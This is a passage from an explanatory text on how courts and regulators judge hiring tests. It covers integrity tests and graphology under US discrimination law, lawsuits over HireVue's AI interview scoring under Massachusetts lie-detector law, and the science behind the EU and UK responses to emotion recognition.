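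In France, Article L1221-8 of the Labour Code requires recruitment methods to be relevant to their purpose, and employers must tell candidates beforehand which methods they will use. The article doesn't mention graphology or require a validation study. A rejected candidate could argue that handwriting is irrelevant to the job, but an employer doesn't have to prove that it is relevant before asking for a sample.

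### Written integrity tests

In the United States, employers who could no longer use the polygraph turned mainly to questionnaires. By 1990 about 6,000 organisations were giving as many as five million integrity tests a year, according to the legal information site FindLaw. Some tests ask openly about dishonesty, for example whether taking small items home from work is stealing. Others ask how often applicants blush or whether they make the bed, and infer honesty from the pattern of answers.

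Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had reviewed the polygraph in 1983, examined these tests in *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990). It found that people connected with the tests' publishers had done nearly all the research. Many studies also lacked good ground truth. Some checked the tests against polygraph results, although nobody had shown that the polygraph was valid for hiring. Others checked them against applicants' admissions of past wrongdoing, which depend partly on how honest the applicants are.

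A better study hires everyone, whatever their score, and waits to see who steals. OTA found five studies that followed people in roughly this way, all by the publisher of the test concerned. In one of them, a company hired 3,790 people and later caught 91 of them stealing:

| | Failed the test | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Caught stealing | 75 | 16 |
| Not caught stealing | 2,145 | 1,554 |

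Of the known thieves, 82% failed the test, but so did 58% of everyone else. Only 3.4% of those who failed were known thieves, compared with 2.4% of all the workers tested. An employer who rejected everyone who failed would have turned away 59% of these workers.

Publishers reply that most workplace theft goes undetected, so some of the 2,145 may have deserved to fail. That is likely, but the study can't show how many, and some of those who passed may also be undetected thieves. If thieves who are good at evading detection are also good at passing the test, the test is less accurate than the study's results suggest.

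OTA concluded that the research did not clearly support or refute the claim that integrity tests predict dishonest behaviour. It refused to call the tests "valid" or "invalid", because some scientists call a test valid if it does slightly better than chance, while most readers would take "valid" to mean that they can fully rely on the test. It also noted that a test's consistency can make its errors more harmful, because an honest applicant who fails a highly consistent test may fail it at one employer after another, whereas interviewers make different mistakes about the same person.

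Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990) quickly responded in *Integrity Testing*, warning that the review might mislead businesses and state legislatures. A later review, *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, found that the tests had positive validity across settings. But *"Integrity testing" for personnel selection* (1993) argued that even under charitable assumptions, the tests wrongly flag too many people. Both conclusions can be right when known thieves are as rare as in the study above.

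OTA left Congress to decide whether anyone should have to prove that integrity tests work, and who that should be. FindLaw describes no federal regulation of the tests but reports that a few states restricted them under their polygraph laws. In Rhode Island, for example, an integrity test may not be the "primary basis" of an employment decision.

### How discrimination law came to require evidence

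The general US rule comes from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to an employer that required a high school education or a pass in a standardised intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion in which the Justice Department seeks to narrow the ruling, recounts the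 case's history.

Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court found an employer's validation study inadequate, which meant that employers could not satisfy a court just by producing a study. Albemarle's study compared test scores with supervisors' rankings, but nobody could tell what standard the supervisors had used, so the ground truth was doubtful. It also covered only experienced white workers, whereas the company gave the tests to new applicants, who were younger and often not white. This second flaw was a failure of external validity, although the Court did not use the term.

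In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, a selection method with an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. They recognise three kinds of evidence:

- Criterion-related validity: data show that results predict, or correlate significantly with, important parts of work behaviour. An employer might compare applicants' test scores with their later output.
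- Content validity: the test is a representative sample of the job, such as a typing test for a typist.
- Construct validity: the test measures a characteristic, such as patience, that is important for doing the job well.

A graphologist would struggle to supply any of them. The correlations between graphologists' ratings and job performance largely disappear when the content of the text is neutral, few jobs consist mainly of handwriting, and studies have not shown that handwriting measures determination or honesty.

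Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991 who must prove what, after the Supreme Court had ruled that workers carried the burden of persuasion throughout. The worker must now show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then "demonstrate" that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that is equally effective and has less disparate impact, but that the employer refuses to adopt.

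### The four-fifths rule

Employers commonly use the four-fifths rule to decide whether a hiring method has an adverse impact. Under this rule, there is evidence of adverse impact if a company hires from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate.

Suppose a company asks 100 men and 100 women for handwriting samples and lets a graphologist choose whom to hire. The graphologist chooses 50 men and 36 women. The women's rate is 72% of the men's, so under the Guidelines the company has to validate the method or stop relying on it in this way. If the graphologist had chosen 42 women, the ratio would have been 84%, and the company normally would not have had to validate the method, even though it would have been just as poor.

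The rule does not account for sample size. If a larger company hired 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, the ratio would again be 84%, but with that many applicants the gap would very rarely arise by chance. OTA noted in 1990 that courts might be moving towards stricter statistical tests for this reason.

The duty to validate therefore depends on whether a test disadvantages particular groups, not on how well it works. A test that rejected applicants at random would treat large groups almost equally and would seldom trigger the duty. The available studies, which came from the publishers, indicated that integrity tests did not breach the four-fifths rule, so their users could usually avoid validating them. Graphology might be more likely to breach it, since handwriting gives some clue to the writer's sex. But the rule exists to prevent discrimination, so it protects applicants from worthless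 tests only when those tests also discriminate.

### The 2026 reversal

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional. It argues mainly that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid such results. It cites New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this violated Title VII. The office would keep disparate-impact claims only to uncover probable intentional discrimination. It reads *Griggs* this way, noting that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect.

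On this view, hiring tests are "presumptively job-related". An employer only has to show that a test is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and only a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness" can lead to liability. The worker must also prove that the practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would reduce the disparity. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer can keep its existing practice.

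The office's complaint about cost is partly justified. It counts 34 essential items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity, which is a lot for a small firm. It also argues that the exemption for tests without adverse impact helps employers less than it appears to, because almost every practice affects some group and an employer has to analyse its results by race and sex to find out whether a test is exempt.

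But the remedy does much more than simplify paperwork. An employer whose graphologist rejected too many women would need data under the Guidelines, but only a plausible story under the opinion. Graphologists have always been able to supply one, for example that a sales manager should be determined and that forceful writing looks determined. King and Koehler's experiments show how easily people accept such a link without evidence. The presumption is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 amendment, which requires the employer to demonstrate that a practice is job-related.

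Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, made a similar objection on July 1. They argued that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination, since its original text also prohibits practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They criticised the opinion for relying heavily on a concurrence in the New Haven case that no other justice joined. In their view, the new standard would let employers use poorly validated screening methods, including AI tools, without checking them against the job's requirements.

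Other agencies have begun to act on the opinion. On July 31 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, issued an interim rule removing references to the Guidelines from its regulations. The rule kept the requirements that federal hiring methods be job-related, professionally developed and based on a sound analysis of the job. A federal agency that wanted to use graphology would still have to meet those requirements, but the rule removed the detailed standards for judging whether it had.

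The EEOC planned to finalize its own withdrawal of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). A separate proposal would end the duty to keep validation records. The White House was reviewing the withdrawal in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but the commission does not appear to have published a final rule by early December. In October, it also voted to rescind related 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026).

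None of this changes Title VII. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that it can make binding rules under that law only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so it cannot create or abolish the employer's burden. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts, and workers and state agencies can still sue. Without the Guidelines, employers also lose an accepted method of defending their tests. National Law Review says courts may keep using the same validation principles and advises employers to keep their records.

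## Software that scores recorded job interviews

Large employers often screen applicants with recorded interviews, in which the applicant answers set questions on camera without an interviewer. Software may then turn the recording into a score. Such software has borrowed from polygraphs in measuring bodily signals, from graphology in inferring personality from outward signs, and from integrity tests in using questions about honesty. HireVue, a US company, sells the best-known system. Rejected applicants have challenged it mainly under a Massachusetts law against lie detectors, and the judges in the leading cases have not examined whether the software works.

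### From a recording to a score

Suppose a retailer wants software to screen applicants for its call centre. To build it, the developer first collects recorded answers from people such as current staff or earlier applicants. A program then reduces each recording to a set of numbers, called features. Speech recognition turns the answers into text, and some features describe that text, including its length, the terms it uses and how closely it resembles other people's answers. Others describe the pitch, pace and pauses of the voice, and features can also describe smiles, frowns and eye contact.

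The developer also has to decide what the software should predict. This can be trained assessors' ratings of the recorded answers, or later outcomes such as sales figures or supervisors' appraisals. The developer then trains a model to combine the features into predictions that come as close as possible to those ratings or outcomes. When a new applicant records an interview, the software extracts the same features, runs them through the model and sends the employer a score.

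Brendan Baker, a rejected applicant, filed the *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) against the pharmacy chain CVS. It alleges that HireVue sent recordings to Affectiva, a company that analyses expressions using a standard catalogue of facial movements, and tracked such things as joy, contempt and smirks. HireVue then allegedly combined these with voice and other data into an "employability" score, often using criteria it had worked out with the employer. Some of the complaint's evidence was old, including a 2016 presentation cited to show that HireVue used Affectiva.

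A score's meaning depends heavily on the training data. A model trained on assessors' ratings learns to imitate the assessors, including any prejudice they share. Job outcomes are a better guide in principle, but supervisors' appraisals can be as vague as those in *Albemarle*, and rejected applicants have no job outcomes to train on.

Chance can also make irrelevant features look predictive. If a developer checks 200 features that have nothing to do with performance, about ten will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A model built on those ten would seem to work on the staff whose recordings were used to train it but fail on everyone else, so the developer has to test it on other people. Even a model that passes this test may not work for another employer or job.

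Software normally gives the same recording the same score every time, which is an advantage over a tired recruiter. But the same applicant might get a different score if they recorded the interview the next day or in worse light, or if the speech recognition made errors because of their accent.

### Judging character from faces

Facial scoring is more like physiognomy, which judges character from the face, than like phrenology, to which critics often compare it. Phrenologists in the nineteenth century judged character from the shape of the skull. Practitioners of both treated a physical feature as a sign of character, and their measurements made ordinary prejudice look like science.

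Machine learning can repeat the mistake in a less obvious way. In the essay *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov examined a study whose software seemed to distinguish photographs of criminals from those of other people. In the published examples, the non-criminals wore white collars and seemed to smile faintly, while the criminals frowned. The software could have used these differences to separate the two groups without learning anything about criminality.

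Comparing the better modern studies to phrenology is a little unfair, because they at least test their predictions on people the software has not seen. For *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020) collected 31,367 photographs from 12,447 volunteers who had also filled in a personality questionnaire. They trained neural networks to predict the questionnaire scores from the photographs. The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.24, and the highest was 0.36, for conscientiousness in men. With a correlation of 0.24, software that picks the more extraverted of two people, for example, will be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

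The statistical result is real, but the objection about collars and smiles applies here too. The volunteers supplied their own pictures, and a conscientious person may well choose a tidier or better-lit one. The networks might then have detected how people present themselves rather than anything about the face, and an applicant who knew this could simply take a better photograph.

An employer also wants to predict job performance rather than questionnaire scores. Suppose conscientiousness correlates at 0.2 with performance in some job, and the software's estimate of conscientiousness from a photograph correlates at 0.36 with the trait. If the photograph reveals nothing else relevant, the estimate's correlation with performance is about 0.36 × 0.2, or 0.07. The software would then pick the better of two workers about 52% of the time.

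In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) did not use a questionnaire. They applied a method of this kind to the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 business school graduates and found that the resulting personality scores predicted pay and seniority. They reported that the scores added about as much to the prediction as grades and test results did. But pay is a poor measure of ability here, because employers see faces too. If employers already favour people who look a certain way, software that learns which faces go with higher pay will learn that preference. The researchers warned that using such scores in hiring could lead to discrimination.

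### HireVue and facial analysis

In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate HireVue. EPIC argued that HireVue treated applicants unfairly by using facial data and secret algorithms whose results they couldn't check, and deceived them by denying that it used facial recognition. The FTC doesn't have to act on such complaints, and it brought no public case before HireVue changed its product.

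HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped using facial analysis in new assessments. It said its own research had found that visual analysis added little to what the software could learn from language. Studies of graphology had reached a similar conclusion about handwriting. HireVue's finding was a reason to stop analysing faces, but it did not show how well language predicts job performance. The company later stopped analysing voices too and now scores a written transcript, according to New England Biz Law Update's *Federal judge allows lawsuit against CVS to proceed* (2024), which cites the Boston Globe.

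HireVue also publicised an outside audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. The audit examined fairness and bias in one use of the product, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who read the audit, wrote in *Fast Company* in 2021 that it had not examined facial analysis or predictions of employee performance, the main targets of criticism. He thought HireVue had overstated what the audit showed.

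A bias audit can be useful without showing whether the scores are valid, since even random scores can pass a basic fairness test. To check validity, the auditor would have needed something like the validation studies described in the Uniform Guidelines, such as a comparison of applicants' scores with their later job performance.

Applicants can also sue under privacy law, which again avoids the question of accuracy. Three applicants sued HireVue under an Illinois law, accusing it of collecting facial and voice data without proper consent. Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reports that they dropped the case in January 2026, two months after a judge refused to dismiss it.

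### The Massachusetts definition of a lie detector

The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act covers only polygraphs and similar mechanical or electrical devices. Massachusetts's *Section 19B* is broader, covering any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" if someone operates it or uses its results for the purpose of "purporting to assist in or enable the detection of deception". It also covers tests that purport to verify truthfulness or diagnose honesty. An employer may not give such a test to an applicant or even request one.

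The word "purporting" means that a test can count as a lie detector under this law even if it cannot detect lies. A Massachusetts employer who connected job applicants to a fake lie detector, as researchers did with students in the experiment described earlier, would probably break the law. Getting useful admissions this way would be no defence.

A vendor that advertises that its interview software can assess applicants' honesty gives them evidence that the software is illegal. Neither the vendor nor an employer can escape the law by proving that the software does or doesn't work.

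Legislators have good reasons to write a law this way. Rejected applicants can seldom prove that a test is inaccurate, and legislators may object to employers testing people's honesty, however accurately. But under such a law a court has no reason to examine the science, so other employers can't learn from its decisions whether the software works.

Massachusetts also requires every job application to carry a notice that lie detector tests are unlawful in employment. Applicants can bring class actions, with minimum damages of $500 per violation, so a class of 10,000 could claim $5 million. This helps explain why one CVS applicant's case grew into dozens of class actions.

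### Baker v. CVS

Baker applied to CVS for a supply chain job around January 2021 and took a HireVue interview. The complaint lists questions that these interviews can include, such as "What does integrity mean to you?" and what the applicant would do if they saw someone cheating on a test. CVS did not hire him. He claimed that the interview was an illegal lie detector test, that CVS had left the required notice off its application form, and that he would have refused the interview if he had known what it was.

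Most of Baker's evidence came from HireVue's publicity. HireVue said in one passage that video interviewing could help employers "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers". Another passage, about conscientious employees, mentioned "an innate sense of integrity and honor", and a HireVue patent listed honesty among many qualities an interview might cover. These statements show that HireVue was willing to associate its product with judging honesty. They are weaker evidence that the software scored Baker's honesty, because the first passage was about video interviews in general and could refer to a recruiter watching the recording.

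CVS asked the court to dismiss only the claim about the notice. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would give the plaintiff a case. Judge Patti Saris denied the motion in *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* in February 2024. She held that the missing notice had harmed Baker enough for him to sue in federal court, because a notice "would have primed him to view the interview more critically". She added that applicants who had never taken a HireVue interview might be in a different position.

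CVS had not contested the claim that the interview was a lie detector, so Saris didn't decide whether it was and had no reason to ask whether the software could judge integrity. Her opinion describes software that analyses facial expressions, but only because she had to accept Baker's account. HireVue announced the end of facial analysis around the month Baker applied, so the description may already have been out of date.

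Baker settled his individual claims in July 2024, according to Law360's *Man, CVS Settle Claims Employment Interview Included Undisclosed AI Lie Detector* (2024). Within two months his lawyers had filed proposed class actions against two more retailers, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). Some of the later suits did not involve software. In 2025 a state judge dismissed claims against employers that had left out the required lie detector notice but did not use such tests in hiring, Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly (2025) reported. The applicants could not show that the omission had harmed them.

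### Saint Cyr v. JPMorgan Chase

Mozart Saint Cyr applied to JPMorgan Chase in 2023 and 2024, and says the bank asked him to take a HireVue interview. His complaint resembled Baker's. *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal Lie Detection?* (2025), by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, summarises his allegations that the software analysed his language, tone and facial cues, and could evaluate traits including integrity.

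This time the employer contested the main claim, and Judge Brian Murphy dismissed the claim in October 2025. He held that Saint Cyr had shown only that HireVue interviews could serve as lie detector tests, not that JPMorgan had used one for that purpose. Employers set their own criteria for the scores and might want the scores for many lawful reasons. HireVue's marketing was relevant only to whether JPMorgan had an unlawful purpose, and Murphy did not think it made such a purpose plausible enough.

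Murphy, quoted in Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Employment* (2025), illustrated the point with an IQ test. If an employer believed that people with certain IQs were deceitful and tested applicants to find them, the test would probably violate the statute, "notwithstanding the apparent silliness of that usage". The statute can therefore prohibit a lie detector that doesn't work, but it would allow an employer to use software that could detect lies if the employer wanted only to assess communication skills.

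The decision fits the words of the statute, but it sets a standard that is hard for applicants to meet. Saint Cyr knew the interview questions and what HireVue said about its product, but he couldn't see which criteria JPMorgan had chosen or how its recruiters used the score. A plaintiff normally gets that information only after the complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

Without a viable lie detector claim, Saint Cyr also lacked the injury he needed to sue in federal court over the missing notice, so Murphy sent that claim back to state court. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (2026) listed his appeal for argument on July 28, 2026. The judges appeared doubtful that the software was the kind of test the law prohibits, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical That JPMorgan AI Tool Broke Mass. Law*. They do not appear to have ruled by early December.

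### Korn v. Amazon

The third case involved a questionnaire rather than video. Justin Korn sued Amazon in June 2025 over its Workstyle Assessment, which asks applicants to rate statements about topics such as planning, persistence and reliability. The link to lie detection comes from what Amazon told applicants. According to HR Dive, it said that it "uses mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses", and gave attempts to fabricate as an example. Being caught might hurt an applicant's chances in that application and in future ones.

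On February 18, 2026, Judge William Young ruled that Korn had plausibly described a lie detector test and allowed the suit to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Unable to Slip Job-Seeker's Lie Detector AI Claims* (2026). He did not decide whether Amazon had broken the law, and his ruling did not depend on whether Amazon's mechanisms could spot a fabricated answer or whether the assessment could identify good workers.

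Amazon may well have meant the warning mainly to discourage cheating. Many online tests carry a similar warning, which can work even if the detection behind it is poor. The warning hurt Amazon in court because it was the employer's own statement of what it used the test for, which Saint Cyr's complaint had lacked. Another decision that month suggests that the wording matters. AT&T had asked applicants to answer honestly but, unlike Amazon, had not said it would check, and a Massachusetts judge dismissed a suit arguing that the instruction turned its job assessment into a lie detector (Manganis, 2026, *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*).

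The law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers to avoid vendors that promise "honesty scoring" or "deception detection", and to ask their existing vendors to change such language. The Employer Handbook's *Is Your Hiring Assessment a Lie Detector in Disguise?* advises employers not to describe a personality test as verifying truthfulness. Fisher Phillips also recommends tying the scores to skills the job requires, which would move employers closer to validating them. But the Massachusetts law doesn't require that step, and changing the marketing language is much cheaper. A vendor could rename its integrity score "reliability" without changing the model. An employer who used the score to screen out liars would still be breaking the law, but a rejected applicant would be even less likely to find out.

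## Emotion recognition from faces and voices

Regulators in the UK and the European Union have considered the science behind emotion recognition, which infers people's emotions from their faces, voices and other bodily signals. Judges in the Massachusetts cases never had to decide whether interview software could assess people accurately. Since February 2025 the EU has banned most uses of emotion recognition at work and in education, partly because of doubts about its scientific basis. Those doubts come largely from research on faces and apply less directly to voices.

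### From a movement to an emotion

Suppose a call centre uses webcams and software to find out which employees are angry. The software first detects movements, such as lowered eyebrows and tightened lips. It then classifies the combination as a scowl and infers that the employee is angry. A manager may then conclude that the employee is rude to customers. Software that analyses voices makes the same kind of inference from features such as pitch, loudness and speed.

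Any of these steps can go wrong. In poor light the software may miss a movement. An employee may scowl because she is concentrating, and an angry employee may smile, especially at a customer. Even if an employee is angry, the cause may be a frozen computer rather than the caller. A loud voice is just as ambiguous, since people also raise their voices on a bad line.

Even small children can smile when they are disappointed. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which the psychologist Pamela Cole and her colleagues promised preschool children a gift and then gave them something disappointing, such as broken sunglasses, in beautiful wrapping. The children smiled and said thank you when they faced a smiling stranger, but they also slumped their shoulders and complained about the gift.

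The first step is the easiest to check, because anyone can watch the recording and see whether the employee scowled. Barrett and colleagues argue that commercial products sold as emotion readers detect only facial movements. A vendor's accuracy figure may not show that a product does more than that. If people label photographs as angry or happy and the software reproduces 95% of those labels, the vendor can report 95% accuracy even though nobody has checked what the people in the photographs felt.

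### What the 2019 review found

Barrett and colleagues, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, examined what they call the common view of emotional expressions, which holds that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have their own facial expression that other people can recognize. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The studies involved adults from several cultures, infants, children and people blind from birth. Some measured how people move their faces during an emotion, and others measured which emotions observers infer from a face.

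The review set four criteria. Before anyone could infer anger from a scowl, research would have to show:

- Reliability: people usually scowl when they are angry. This is closer to sensitivity than to reliability in the usual sense.
- Specificity: people seldom scowl when they are not angry.
- Generalisability: both of these hold in other studies, situations and cultures. This is a form of external validity.
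- Validity: the person who scowls really is angry.

The main figures on reliability come from a 2018 meta-analysis by Duran and Fernandez-Dols, which covered 47 studies and 3,599 people. On average, people made the expected face in 19% of emotional episodes, with a range of 15% to 25% across individual emotions. When researchers measured the strength of both the expression and the emotion, the average correlation was 0.32. Both results are better than chance, but software that relied on the expected face would miss about four emotional episodes in five. Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science that angry people scowl about 25% of the time, and that they may also cry, smile or gasp.

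Specificity is harder to judge because most studies do not report how often the expected face appears without the emotion. Barrett and colleagues give examples instead. People who are not happy can deliberately produce a smile that raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, although many psychologists have regarded this smile as a sign of genuine happiness. Happy people also do not produce it reliably. In one study, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters smiled this way, all of them while interacting with someone, and in another, only 25 of 119 did. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being.

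Few studies measure how often people scowl when they are not angry, but a manager would need that figure to interpret a scowl. Suppose the call centre's software analyses 1,000 moments in an employee's week, and she is angry in 40 of them. If she scowls in a quarter of those, the software correctly flags 10. If she also scowls in 5% of the other 960, because she is confused or concentrating, it wrongly flags another 48. Only about one scowl in six then comes from anger, even though the software detected every scowl correctly. The 5% is an assumption, and the one-in-six result depends on it.

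Evidence that facial expressions are universal is weaker than commonly believed. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured how people in remote, small-scale societies move their faces spontaneously when they feel an emotion. Researchers had mostly relied on posed faces and observers' guesses. In a study published in 1972, the psychologist Paul Ekman asked Fore people in Papua New Guinea to show how their faces would look in various stories. American students, choosing from six emotion words, picked the intended emotion 73% of the time for happiness and 51% for anger, but only 18% for fear, about the rate expected by chance. Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, later labelled photographs that Ekman had taken of the Fore, and their labels matched his no more often than chance.

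Giving observers a list of words can also create agreement. The review reports that this method makes expressions appear universal even when researchers invent both the emotion and the matching face. People who pose an emotion match the stereotype much more closely than people who feel one, so software trained on posed photographs would learn to recognise faces that people seldom make.

Validity has hardly been studied, because researchers cannot observe anger directly. They have to infer it from what people report, from the situation or from observers' opinions. In one experiment, babies scowled when a researcher took away a cookie. The babies may have been angry, confused or generally distressed, and without ground truth researchers cannot tell which.

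The review found good evidence against the claim that each emotion has one diagnostic facial expression, and too little evidence to support more cautious claims. It did not conclude that facial movements are meaningless. Software that also used information about the situation and the person's habits might do better. The researchers considered it premature to use the technology to decide what people feel.

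### The case for basic emotions

Many psychologists still defend Ekman's theory that people everywhere share a set of basic emotions, each with a typical expression. In their view, people modify or suppress these expressions according to social rules, their own aims and their culture, so not everyone who is angry looks the same. Keltner and Cordaro, who take a broadly similar approach, accept that no set of facial movements or vocal cues matches every experience of an emotion.

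*A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* gives an evolutionary reason for the variation. People display an emotion if doing so brought more benefit than harm over evolutionary history. For example, a parent benefits from showing a child fear of a dangerous animal. Jealousy and regret seem to have no distinctive facial expression, while pride and shame show in the body.

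On this view, the figures in the meta-analysis may be low partly because people hide their feelings. Laboratory experiments may also produce emotions too mild to show on the face, although studies of everyday settings have given similar results. Barrett and colleagues reply that facial expressions vary far more than suppression and cultural habits can explain.

Psychologists need to settle this argument, but neither answer helps an employer much. If people follow social rules about hiding anger, they will surely follow them at work in front of a manager's camera, so the software would miss most angry employees even if the theory were right.

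A later study gives each side some support. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that evoked 13 emotions. It reports that the actors' faces were moderately reliable and specific only for fear, happiness and surprise. Some emotions may therefore have a fairly typical expression, at least among people trying to convey them. But observers judged the same faces differently once they had read the scenario.

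Better evidence would come from studies of faces during real emotions. But *From seeing to showing*, a review of the neuroscience, points out that the field has focused on how people perceive expressions rather than how they produce them.

### The UK warning

In October 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned organisations to assess the risks of "emotion analysis technologies" before using them. Its definition included systems that analyse gaze, gait, heartbeat and skin moisture as well as faces. Polygraphs also record some of these signals. The ICO's examples included wearable devices for monitoring workers and systems that register students for exams using their speech, eye movements and head movements.

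Stephen Bonner, the deputy commissioner, said of the products on the market, "They may not work yet, or indeed ever." He added that the ICO had not yet seen any emotion AI develop in a way that satisfied data protection requirements. The ICO worried that inaccurate judgments about people would lead to discrimination. It published two reports on biometric technologies in the same week, but in the warning it cited no study and gave no error rate, so a company that disagreed had no specific evidence to rebut.

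In the warning, the ICO threatened to use its existing powers under data protection law to investigate organisations that acted irresponsibly. It did not ban anything or create a new rule. Bonner also said the only sustainable uses of biometrics would be those "backed by science". This puts the burden of proof on whoever uses the software, but in practice nobody has to produce the evidence until the ICO opens an investigation.

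The ICO promised guidance on biometric technologies by spring 2023. That August it published research on public attitudes, including a focus group with 12 people aged 15 to 17. The ICO's summary of this work lists no investigation of an emotion analysis product.

### The EU ban

The EU went further and made some uses illegal. The European Commission's text of Recital 44, which explains the ban but is not a rule, lists three shortcomings of emotion recognition systems: "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett and colleagues had listed the same three in the same order and in almost the same words. The recital does not cite them, but its drafters probably took the list from their review, directly or indirectly.

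The review described shortcomings in research on faces. The drafters changed its meaning in the recital by attributing those shortcomings to AI systems, including systems that analyse voices and gestures, without anyone having to test the systems first. The recital also omits the fourth criterion, validity, even though validity has the least evidence behind it.

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to companies that sell such systems and to employers and schools that use them. An authority does not have to prove that a system is inaccurate or has harmed anyone, and a maker cannot avoid the ban with a good validation study. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*.

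Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission published its interpretation in the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They extend the ban to systems that infer intentions, which Article 5(1)(f) does not mention. They also say that a company cannot avoid the ban by relabelling emotions as attitudes, whereas a vendor in Massachusetts might benefit from renaming its integrity score.

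The guidelines allow software to detect a smile but not to conclude that the person is happy. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. It is less clear whether a supermarket may count its cashiers' smiles and leave managers to draw their own conclusions.

"Workplace" has a broad meaning that includes job applicants, trainees and volunteers. An employer in the EU could not, for example, score applicants' joy and contempt, as Baker alleged HireVue's software did. The guidelines give many other examples:

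| Setting | Prohibited | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Tracking employees' anger through webcams and voice recognition | Tracking customers' anger from their voices |
| Supermarket | Using cameras to track employees' happiness | Using cameras to detect suspicious customers, with safeguards and without tracking employees |
| Online exam | Detecting whether students are anxious | Tracking students' eyes to detect unauthorised material |
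| Language-learning app | Emotion recognition in an app that a school requires | The same app when someone chooses to use it privately |
| Writing | Inferring emotion from the way someone types | Inferring the tone of an article from its words |

The last distinction follows from the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which covers only biometric data. Typing rhythm counts as biometric because it is a feature of a person's behaviour, while the words someone types do not. The distinction makes legal sense but has little to do with accuracy. The Commission gives no evidence that software infers emotions better from words than from faces.

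### Unequal power and the safety exception

Caso objects that the EU doubts the science but prohibits only some uses, and this objection is strongest against the safety exception. The guidelines would generally prohibit an employer from measuring workers' anxiety in an office but might allow it at a dangerous machine, even though the software may be no more accurate there.

The exception is narrow. Software that detects tired pilots and drivers does not need it, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion. The European Commission interprets "safety" as protecting life and health, not property, so an employer could not use the exception to look for thieves. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices. Helping an autistic employee understand colleagues' expressions could qualify, but monitoring staff for stress, burnout or depression would not.

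The harm from a false alarm also differs. A machine operator whom the software wrongly flags might only have to take a short break, while an office worker might lose a promotion. Weak evidence can justify the break but not the lost promotion. The guidelines keep these uses separate by forbidding employers to use safety data to assess performance.

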